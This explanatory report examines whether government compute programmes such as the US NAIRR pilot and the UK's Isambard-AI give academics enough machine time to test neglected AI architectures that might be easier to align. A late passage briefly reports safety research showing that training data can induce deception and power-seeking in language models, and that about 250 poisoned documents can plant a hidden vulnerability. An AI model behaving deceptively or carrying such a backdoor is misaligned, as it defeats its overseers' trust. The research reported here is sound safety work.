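# Public computing power for academic and safety researchers, and whether it can change which kind of AI is built

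## What is public compute, and how could it change which kind of AI is built?

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most current models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by showing it examples and adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch, until the outputs are good enough to use. Nearly all of that work is multiplying big grids of numbers, which developers do on specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which chipmakers first sold for video games and animation.

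Public compute is computing power that a government pays for or arranges and provides to researchers free or below cost. Two current examples are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot and the UK's AI Research Resource. Researchers apply for an allocation, which is a fixed amount of machine time for a set period.

Governments tend to justify spending on public compute by citing national competitiveness and the training of skilled people. A more ambitious hope is that it could affect which kind of AI is built. Companies do most large-scale AI development, and they concentrate on one family of designs. Researchers with access to large computers might test other designs, and some of those might have better alignability, meaning it would be easier to make them do what their developers intend and to check that they do.

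### Measuring a training run

A training run is the process that turns an untrained network into a working model. People usually measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The notation 1e18 FLOP means a one followed by eighteen zeros. FLOP per second, by contrast, is a measure of a chip's speed. Machine time is counted in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour. Supercomputer centres often count node-hours instead. A node holds several chips, so an hour on a four-chip node equals four GPU-hours.

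Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about efficiency. Nvidia's H100, the most common chip in large AI machines by mid-2024, has a peak speed near 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume that runs average 40% of peak speed. At that rate, an H100-class chip does about 1.4e18 FLOP an hour (990 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds), so a thousand GPU-hours come to about 1.4e21 FLOP and a million to about 1.4e24. The older A100, with a peak of about 310 trillion operations a second, does roughly a third as much.

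These are round numbers that assume skilled users. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed real training code on the kinds of GPUs universities own, and found that estimates based only on peak speed were about six times too optimistic for untuned code. A research group new to large machines may get much less out of an allocation than the conversion suggests.

### Architectures and paradigms

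A neural network's architecture determines which calculations it performs, in what order, and how information passes between them. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token by drawing on the others through a mechanism called attention. During training, it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips built for parallel work. State space models, such as Mamba, instead keep a compact running summary of the text. Text diffusion models start from noise or blanks and refine a whole passage over several steps.

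A paradigm combines an architecture with a training method. In the prevailing paradigm, developers train large transformers to predict the next token across enormous collections of text, then train them further on human feedback or on tasks with checkable answers. Most frontier models, those at or near the best general capability of their time, are built this way.

The more broadly people define the current AI paradigm, the harder it looks to leave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, defines it by three broad ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and inventing algorithms that do so more efficiently. By that definition, a successor to the transformer, trained on the same chips with much the same methods, would count as progress within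 the paradigm. The paper's examples of a departure from it are systems that barely learn at all and computer emulations of human brains.

### The chain from machine time to safer AI

For public compute to produce safer AI by way of neglected designs, five things have to happen:

1. Researchers outside the companies receive a useful amount of compute.
2. They spend it on designs that companies neglect.
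3. They carry the tests to a scale at which the results convince other people.
4. Companies or states take up the design.
5. The design is easier to align than whatever it replaces.

Any of these can fail. A programme may spread its machine time over so many projects that none can train a sizeable model. Researchers with a generous allocation may prefer to refine transformers, or to apply existing models to chemistry or medicine, and may have good scientific reasons for doing so.

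Convincing others that a new design works is hard because small tests can mislead. A design that beats the transformer at a hundred million parameters may lose at ten billion. Researchers usually address this by training a series of increasingly large models and fitting a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. This staged testing, called de-risking, continues until others can judge whether a large investment in the design is sound. It costs far more than the first demonstration and earns less academic credit for novelty.

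Companies may not adopt a new architecture even when the evidence for it is good, because they would have to rebuild software, retrain staff and delay other work. Some people still expect adoption because they believe earlier architectures came out of free academic research, but that historical claim needs checking before anyone relies on it.

A neglected AI design is not necessarily safe. Shah and colleagues say that many of their safety plans would stop being appropriate if a new paradigm displaced the current one, so a change of design could make years of alignment work unusable. They also cite research on a trade-off in current architectures, which gain highly parallel training but lose some capacity for long chains of sequential reasoning. They give this limit as one reason to think that a particular danger, an AI system whose goals drift as it reasons its way to new concepts, may not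 arise without significant architectural innovation. An architecture that removed the limit might be more capable and harder to align.

All five steps must also succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, all five would succeed one time in 32. A programme that backs many projects has better odds because it gets more than one try, but some problems would affect every project, such as rules that forbid large allocations or companies that have no interest in switching.

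### Why companies might neglect alternatives

The argument depends on companies leaving promising designs untested. Shah and colleagues explain why companies might do so. Their safety plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and they defend this assumption partly by describing the obstacles a rival paradigm would face.

Developers have bought chips and built data centres expecting the current approach to keep working, and commitments of that size are costly to change. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. It would be difficult to use the same infrastructure as efficiently for a new paradigm. Expertise is also concentrated in the current approach. Companies pay for skills that fit it, and universities and online courses teach them; AI courses on the teaching platform Coursera drew 6.8 million enrolments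 in 2023. People with those skills are best placed to improve the approach they already know.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep the current approach. While it continues to deliver better models, investing in an unproven one is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and success would strand assets the company already owns. Shah and colleagues add that they know of no mature alternative, or even a nascent one, that comes near to competing. They admit that this argument is not decisive, since science has had many paradigm shifts. It is also partly circular, because an approach that receives little investment is unlikely to look mature.

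They also raise an objection to their own case. If frontier training keeps getting more expensive, the reward for finding something cheaper grows too. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment, but the objection has grown stronger since they wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. An architecture that cut such a bill by a tenth would save $5 billion a year, and it would be odd if companies were not looking for one. But cost pressure gives them no comparable reason to look for designs that are easier to align, so they are likely to most neglect designs whose main advantage is safety and that cost more to run.

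Google DeepMind is a leading developer within the current paradigm, so its account is well informed about incentives but hardly neutral about rival paradigms. Its section on alternatives also gives no figures for what companies spend on them. The account defines the current paradigm broadly, which matters because the argument from sunk investment is strong against radical departures but a good deal weaker against new architectures. Data centres full of GPUs, and engineers who know how to train neural networks on them, would be nearly useless to a paradigm without learning, but a new kind of neural network could use most of both.

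Existing chips can also hold back new architectures. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the algorithms by the late 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter should change. But the general-purpose processors of the time were bad at the large numbers of multiplications that deep networks need, because data had to pass one piece at a time through a single channel between processor and memory. Neural networks became widely accepted about three decades later, after researchers in the 2000s started using GPUs developed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats; a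 year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker argues that specialised AI chips have made the hardware lottery harsher. According to figures she cites, designing a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years. The investment pays off only if the chip's intended use lasts more than about three years, so designers optimise for models that already have customers. Her modern example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts make up wholes. Two Google researchers reported in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, which favour plain matrix multiplication.

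That case shows that pursuing ideas poorly suited to the available hardware is harder, but not that the field lost anything by neglecting them. Capsule networks might have disappointed on perfect hardware too, and Hooker grants that it is hard to establish what would have happened with other machines. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models. Chips tuned for transformers could keep developers using them, even though text diffusion, which lacks efficient hardware, may turn out better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) counters that researchers can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, and so help create the demand that gets those chips made.

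Public compute, as governments normally supply it, does little to remove this obstacle. A US workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), found that most universities were using Nvidia A100s, some had H100s, and all were waiting for Nvidia's next generation. It also found that most AI researchers need accelerators like those companies use to pre-train their models. A national machine full of the same GPUs lets academics test designs that run well on GPUs, but it would help designs that need other hardware only by letting them run slowly for longer.

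### How wide the gap has become

Universities once trained many of the field's largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers about 650 models that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task. It excludes models notable only for wide use, because companies find users more easily and would have dominated the list. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their period, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up solely of industry researchers produced about 81% of these high-compute models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters that appeared that year, industry laboratories built 16 on their own and academic institutions built one.

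The same group compared the hardware behind papers at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with an industry author reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academic teams, and around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. A broader test covered about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in 25 sub-fields. Where compute-related words became 10% more common in abstracts, the share of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%.

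That last result is a correlation between word counts and authorship, so it can't distinguish academics who lacked machines from those who took jobs in industry or preferred other questions. Besiroglu and colleagues allow for this by listing a lack of engineering staff and academics' more varied interests, alongside money, among the causes of the divide. They also report that academics adapted by studying what companies released. In 2021, about 3% of NeurIPS papers investigated BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018, or its close relatives. Free models help researchers who could never have trained them, but Besiroglu and colleagues warn that such models can become standards and block competing designs. If that happens, academic work reinforces the prevailing architecture, and the company that released it pays nothing for that work.

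Besiroglu and colleagues want governments to provide public compute and direct it to four kinds of research that industry is likely to underprovide: understanding and scrutinising large models; safety, security and robustness; open models for problems with little commercial return, such as neglected tropical diseases; and uncertain, high-reward work that might lead to new paradigms. The proposal to test neglected designs falls under the fourth kind, and the wish for designs that can be aligned falls under the second. Besiroglu and colleagues call their recommendations preliminary. Their data concern the size of the divide and offer little evidence on whether public compute would close it.

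Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics over three weeks in April 2024 about the computing power they could use. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several nodes, which rules out most large models however many chips the cluster has. Only 10% had access to H100s. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower.

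The researchers recruited a small sample, 50 people at 35 institutions, by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. People annoyed about their equipment may have been more willing to answer. Access to hardware also varied widely. One respondent at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer, while another described a Swiss initiative that would give the country's universities 10,000 H100s to share. The figures are now out of date, and newer chips will have reached many of these departments.

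Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what such equipment can train. With well-tuned code, four A100s could reproduce Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, in 18 days, compared with 41 days for untuned code. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters would take 71 days, one with 6.9 billion would take 170, and a Mamba model with 2.8 billion would take 133. These times are not a fair comparison of the two architectures, because each model kept its original training recipe. An academic group could try out a new design at up to about a billion parameters without outside help, but a series of larger models would occupy its machines for years. Only 17% of respondents reported pre-training experiments, all on models below a billion parameters, though most said they would run experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware.

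Ownership of the largest machines has also shifted toward companies. Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, the share of total performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The most powerful public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of the leading company machine, xAI's Colossus. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and it probably covers governments better than companies, so the true public share may be even lower. Public capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for the private sector, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the data. Governments can also use machines they don't own by renting them through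 the cloud.

Later figures cover the companies but give no matching public share. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and part of each total serves customers. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The Swiss initiative's 10,000 chips, generous by academic standards, equal 0.6% of OpenAI's total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips was still doubling every nine months in late 2026, so a public machine of fixed size quickly falls behind.

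The largest single training runs have grown faster than the machines. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Its largest estimate as of September 2025 was about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Newer models may have used more, but companies seldom disclose their training compute, and Epoch AI labels several of its figures for closed models as speculative or infers them from test scores. The Grok 4 estimate is also rough. At 1.4e18 FLOP per H100-hour, the run would have taken about 357 million H100-hours. Epoch AI estimates 246 million, at a cost of about $490 million, and says it relied on vague statements from the company. The two estimates of H100-hours would agree if the chips had run at about 57% of their 16-bit peak.

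Four A100s running for a week, roughly what the survey's typical respondent could use, do about 3e20 FLOP. Grok 4 took well over a million times as much. This gap exaggerates the disadvantage for anyone testing a new architecture, because a persuasive test can be far smaller than a frontier run. At the same rate of conversion, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could do the academic's week of work in about half a second. Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company machines between 2019 and 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. Companies therefore had enough computing power for small and medium-sized tests of almost any architecture. A shortage of chips explains little of why they leave designs untested, and their priorities explain much more, so the case for public compute depends heavily on whether the researchers who receive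 it would choose differently.

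## What do public programmes give researchers today?

Researchers outside AI companies can test different designs only if a programme gives them enough machine time and accepts that kind of project. The US pilot pools machines that others own and spreads the time over many teams. The UK has built its own machines and occasionally makes very large awards, but it aimed the biggest recent awards at AI for science.

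### The NAIRR pilot

The pilot stems from a 2020 law that required the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, and the White House science office to lead a task force on computing for AI research. In January 2023, the task force issued a report that suggested starting with a pilot (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*). President Biden gave NSF 90 days to launch one in an October 2023 executive order, and it opened in January 2024.

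NAIRR has no computer of its own. It pools time on machines that NSF and the Department of Energy already support, such as Delta in Illinois, Frontera in Texas and Summit in Tennessee, and adds donations from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. NSF has variously counted 12 to 14 other federal agencies and 25 to 28 companies and non-profits as partners. Some of the companies donate access to finished models, which helps researchers study or apply those models but not train a different kind.

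Applying is fairly easy. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a request is three pages long, plus up to five pages for references, and an investigator may submit several requests. Awards in the first rounds lasted six months (Virginia Tech, 2024).

The individual awards that recipients have described are small. The University of Utah reported 20,000 hours on Delta for a project on compressing language models, and Bates mentions 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas for protein research by David Baker, a 2024 Nobel laureate in chemistry. Neither source makes clear whether these are hours on one chip or on a whole node, and node-hours would make both awards several times larger. If Utah's are A100 GPU-hours, the award is about 9e21 FLOP, enough to run four or five chips continuously for six months. The typical academic in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues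 could already use four GPUs, though only for days at a time. Two examples can't establish the size of a typical award.

Some company donations allow more. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a short digest of a post by Nvidia, describes the company's contribution as cloud access to at least four of its DGX nodes for at least one month. This is presumably the amount per project, since it would be tiny for a whole national programme. A DGX node normally holds eight GPUs, so the minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours. Microsoft offers networked A100s for larger jobs, but only to select NAIRR projects that develop AI for science.

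The biggest single donation with a published size came from Voltage Park, a cloud company, which NSF says will provide one million H100 GPU-hours. That is about 1.4e24 FLOP. It is worth about $2 million at roughly $2 per H100-hour, the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. One project could use it to run 114 chips for a year. Shared equally among 900 teams, it would give each about 1,100 hours.

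*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimates the whole pilot's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second. It equates this to roughly 5,000 H100s without showing the calculation. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the figure is nearer 3,800 chips, so Nagar and Eaves may have assumed a slower version of the H100. Either number is between 0.2% and 0.3% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The pilot may not have all of that capacity to itself. Columbia University's guide for its applicants, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, notes that many of the pilot's machines also belong to ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers.

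The number of users has grown much faster than any published measure of capacity. Bates counted more than 150 awards in the pilot's first year. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months, and about 900, in all 50 states, after two and a half years. Those totals include people who used NAIRR to teach a class. They measure reach, which was NSF's goal, but show little about how many teams had enough computing time to train a sizeable model.

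### What the new operations centre pays for

In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn NAIRR from a pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years. The money pays for staff and services: a single national web portal, user support, training, a user forum, and coordination among the agencies and companies that supply the machines.

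The US National Science Foundation (NSF) award for the centre that operates the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) does not pay for research chips. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), lets the centre run small supporting systems but bars it from using the award to acquire or operate the hardware on which researchers do their projects. The centre also may not do its own research or run the competitions that decide which machines join NAIRR. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and may renew the award for another five.

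Even if the centre could spend its whole $7 million a year on machine time, it would get about 3.5 million H100-hours at $2 each, enough to run about 400 chips year-round. The size of the budget therefore matters more than the restriction on how the centre spends it. A good portal and competent support could still help researchers get more from existing machines, since groups with untuned code waste much of their allocation.

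New capacity has to come from other budgets. The Texas centre expected to bring a supercomputer called Horizon into operation during 2026. Bates says it has 100 times the AI capability of Frontera, NSF's largest system when he wrote. That multiple sounds larger than it is because Frontera consists mostly of ordinary processors. Horizon will also serve every field of science. NSF also plans state and regional hubs to widen access to computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the award supporting ACCESS ends in 2027. It also finds that researchers at large universities do most of the computing on the national machines.

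Congress has still not established NAIRR in law. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026, but MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that September that the pilot was continuing without permanent status. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. Both accounts can be right, because an agency can make a programme permanent without a statute and later reverse that decision. The same article also reports that NSF began a mass cancellation of grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics. A research group planning a three-year series of training runs would have reason to worry about relying on NAIRR.

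### The UK's machines

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is mainly one large computer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened in full in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU. That is more H100-class chips than Nagar and Eaves attributed to the whole NAIRR pilot in August 2025.

Running continuously, Isambard-AI would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, or nearly 7e25 FLOP. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the whole machine more than seven years. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, published a year after the opening, reports around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, with demand exceeding the available time in every call so far. An equal split would give each project at most 48,000 GPU-hours a year. That is still far more than projects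 got in the machine's early phase, when it had 168 chips. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports that almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 GPU-hours in the first months of 2025, or roughly 1,700 each.

AIRR's second machine is at the University of Cambridge. Until 2026 this was Dawn, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs and supported over 350 projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Its successor, Zenith, uses AMD's MI355X chips. The government spent £36 million on it and expected it to increase the Cambridge centre's power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). Zenith lets British researchers try their designs on chips from another manufacturer. This helps modestly against the hardware lottery, because AMD's chips are also GPUs and favour much the same kind of calculation.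 The University of Cambridge's *Zenith* describes the machine as a platform for AI in science that combines simulation with machine learning, with cancer diagnosis and sea-ice forecasting among its first uses.

The government set a target in January 2025 of expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and has committed an extra £1 billion. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would hold about 109,000 chips, or 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. They would cost £4.5 billion at Isambard-AI's price, so the target depends on newer chips giving far more performance for the money. To grow twentyfold in five years, AIRR would have to double about every 14 months, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If both rates held, AIRR would become very large by academic standards but still fall further behind the companies.

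### How much one project can have

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, runs most of the competitions for AIRR time. The table combines terms from UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* and its *AI open access call*, and an earlier UKRI science call. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the ceiling for companies the government invests in. The last two columns are calculations for a project at its ceiling on H100-class chips.

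| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Chips running non-stop | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 | 1.4e22 |
| Rapid Access (small and medium-sized companies) | up to 20,000 | 3 months | 9 | 2.8e22 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 34 | 2.1e23 |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 228 | 1.4e24 |
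| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 320 or 160 | 2e24 |
| Sovereign AI fund companies | up to 1 million | varies | varies | 1.4e24 |

By November 2026 the UK government's *AI Research Resource* listed only the Gateway and Rapid Access routes. Rapid Access is for companies, so Gateway is the standing route for academics. It provides 10,000 chip-hours, equivalent to running fewer than five chips for three months. Because the chips are fast, this could be enough for one training run of a conventional language model with about seven billion parameters, provided the code was efficient and little went wrong, but not for a series of runs at that size. A team that has used over 90% of its time can ask once for another 5,000 hours.

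Gateway suits first trials well. UKRI lists testing novel algorithms among Gateway's purposes, aims to give successful applicants access within about a month, and has its own staff do a light review. When demand exceeds supply, UKRI chooses among good applications partly at random and favours people who are new to the machines. A group with an untested architecture might do better under these rules than before a panel of experts who all work on transformers.

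Larger awards build on the small ones. The UK government expected applicants to the Innovator route to have completed a Gateway project. If they had not, it treated their first month as a trial and withheld the remaining hours until they had shown that the work could scale. A new architecture needs similar staged testing, but the next stage has to be open when the team is ready. The larger calls have come at irregular intervals, and the Innovator route has closed.

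The 2026 open call offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project, enough for about 2e24 FLOP, or around 1/250 of the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But its total budget was 8 million hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That was enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. UKRI asked each applicant to review up to five other proposals, then sorted the proposals into three tiers and used partial lotteries where needed. The criteria covered ambition, novelty, experience with GPUs, and proof that the research could not progress without more compute. A group with promising small-scale results on a new AI design could have met them all.

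Successful applicants receive only machine time. UKRI provides no money for salaries, so a team needs another grant to pay the engineers who keep a large run going. UKRI can also pause a project to free the machine for urgent national work, although it promises to help reschedule.

### Which subjects qualify

UKRI limited the hours in the open call to proposals in six areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Under the first, it accepted the development of new algorithms and software tools. A new AI architecture could therefore have qualified, but the applicants would have had to present it as a contribution to scientific discovery. A design for modelling very long stretches of DNA might have qualified easily. A language model whose internal workings are easier to inspect would have been harder to fit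 in, and the applicants reviewing it would mostly have had scientific problems of their own to solve.

At least one AIRR call would have been directly open to such a project. In June 2025 the British government's new Sovereign AI Unit invited university and public-sector researchers to use Isambard-AI while it was still in testing. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) put fundamental AI research first among its four priorities, with a preference for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots or other physical bodies. The other priorities were biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security. Applicants had one week to answer 17 questions, which was hardly enough time for groups without a plan ready. They also had to show that they were held back by a lack of compute, not a lack of expertise.

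The Innovator route was open to many kinds of AI research. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes the route's purpose as expanding AI capabilities, wording that favours designs that perform better. Applicants could still have argued for a design that performs about as well and is easier to check, but the scheme did not mention ease of checking.

In the United States, NSF and the Department of Energy first invited proposals for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk. Columbia University's description of a later, broader call lists advancing AI methods among the general focus areas, which should cover new architectures. One of NSF's four stated goals for NAIRR is to advance AI interpretability, security and trust. An American academic working on a neglected design therefore faces few restrictions on subject, but the awards are small. British awards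 have been larger, with more of them tied to science. Alignment researchers can also seek support from the Alignment Project, a separate programme run by the UK AI Security Institute.

### The companies' share

Academics share Isambard-AI with start-ups. The Sovereign AI fund, a £500 million government effort to back British AI companies, can give each company in its portfolio up to a million GPU-hours. The UK government named Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey as the first six companies to receive AIRR time, and was talking to around 30 more. If those six all took the maximum, they would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's capacity for a year. If 30 more companies joined them and did the same, the total would rise to three-quarters.

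In June 2026 the fund doubled the compute available to its companies. In three months it had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours (*We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). That is about 17 months of Isambard-AI's full output. In the announcement, the fund did not state what percentage of AIRR the doubling involved, so the share left for academics is uncertain.

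Start-ups could be suitable recipients for a programme meant to test neglected designs. A small company can hire engineers more easily than a university can, and it has no existing data centres to protect. But investors expect a product within a few years, and the fields the fund listed in its June announcement included drug discovery, cybersecurity and frontier models, but not safety.

Published accounts of company projects also need careful reading. The University of Bristol reports that Prima Mente, which diagnoses dementia from blood samples, used its million GPU-hours for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80 trillion tokens of data. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need 4.8e25 FLOP, 34 times what a million GPU-hours can supply. Either the model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, or the description includes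 training that has not yet been done.

### INCITE, EuroHPC and Canada

The US Department of Energy runs a competition called INCITE, separate from NAIRR, for time on its largest machines. Researchers can apply to use the exascale computers at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, which can perform at least a billion billion high-precision operations a second. One of them, Frontier, was the first machine in the world to reach that speed. INCITE covers science generally, so AI projects compete with simulations, but a University of Maryland group has received an award for work on language models. In 2024 the department put eight of the NAIRR pilot's first 35 projects on Summit and an experimental AI system, and invited researchers who wanted its newest machines to apply to INCITE (U.S. Department of Energy, *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*,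 2024).

Europe shares its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. According to Nagar and Eaves, universities, public bodies and companies can all apply for free computing time on machines such as LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, but companies must agree to publish their results. That condition would matter for an architecture programme, since other developers would need to see a design's test results to be persuaded by it. In late 2024 EuroHPC added AI Factories, which combine computing with support for start-ups and industry. It planned to have 15 by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple its AI capacity.

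Canada's C$890 million supercomputer programme would add to a national platform that already serves more than 20,000 researchers. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 projects in its 2025 competition for a pool of 19,475 reference GPU units. The Alliance weights chips by performance, so a modern GPU counts as several units and the pool holds far fewer than 19,475 chips.

### What the projects are about

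It is hard to tell from the summaries that programmes publish whether this machine time goes to neglected designs. The Department of Energy described the first 35 NAIRR projects by theme. It mentioned language model safety and security, privacy, synthetic data and deepfake detection, as well as permafrost mapping, aquatic science, medical imaging and agricultural pests. None of the themes was a new architecture. Programmes can also apply a subject rule loosely. The call had asked for safe and trustworthy AI, but some of the time went to work on agricultural pests.

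Two sources describe individual projects in enough detail to classify them. Bates describes seven from the NAIRR pilot's first year, and the University of Bristol describes ten from Isambard-AI. The table puts each project in one category, based on its main research question. A project counts as architecture research only if its description mentions a new model structure.

| Main subject | NAIRR | Isambard-AI |
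|---|---|---|
| New architectures | 0 | 0 |
| AI applied to another field | 3 | 6 |
| Safety, security or reliability | 1 | 2 |
| Other AI research | 0 | 2 |
| Teaching | 3 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Utah's test of whether compressed language models stay reliable and trustworthy counts as safety here but could count as efficiency research. A Bristol project that teaches computers to recognise fine details of human movement counts as AI research, though it may eventually be used in dementia care. Reclassifying either project would still leave the top row at zero.

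The sample is small, and press offices chose it. They favour projects that a general reader can understand, and a project on mastitis in cows is easier to explain than one on state space models. Even if the 14 research projects were a random sample, finding no architecture work among them would be consistent with a true share of almost 20%. These summaries therefore can't support an estimate for the roughly 1,000 projects on Isambard-AI or the 800 or more under NAIRR. Classifying all the project descriptions on the NAIRR pilot's website by a fixed rule would give a much better answer for the United States. It would still miss some cases, because a biology project can include a new architecture that its short description leaves out.

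The safety projects are more encouraging about what researchers can do with an allocation. Geodesic Research and the UK AI Security Institute trained language models from scratch on Isambard-AI to test whether stories about dangerous AI in the training data make a model behave worse. They found that such stories produced deception and power-seeking, and that synthetic text about well-behaved AI had a strong opposite effect at just 0.1% of the data. In another project, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute and found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden vulnerability in models of widely different sizes. Both teams needed control over training from the first token, which they couldn't have had with access only to a finished model. They used that control to vary the data, whereas testing a new architecture would mean varying the model itself.

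Bristol's example projects used very different amounts of computing time. A model of British air pollution took two days on one eight-GPU node, or 384 GPU-hours, because the team adapted a system that Nvidia had already trained. A project on financial forecasting used 50,000 GPU-hours, and the one on human movement used 180,000. The largest academic example, a University College London project to build language models for four neglected languages (Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish), had used more than 500,000. Some academics therefore get enough time to train substantial models from scratch.

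## How much compute does it take to show that a new architecture works?

An award of half a million GPU-hours may be ample or far too small, depending on what the researchers want to prove. Inventing an architecture requires only enough machine time to show that the idea runs and learns. Showing that it scales requires training a series of models of increasing size and a matching series of transformers for comparison. Persuading a company to use it in a frontier training run also requires evidence about what happens after the first stage of training, which most academic tests leave out.

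### Inventing a design

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 techniques that later went into leading models. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by capping researchers' compute. A public compute programme has nearly the opposite aim, but both policies depend on how much compute it takes to develop a new idea.

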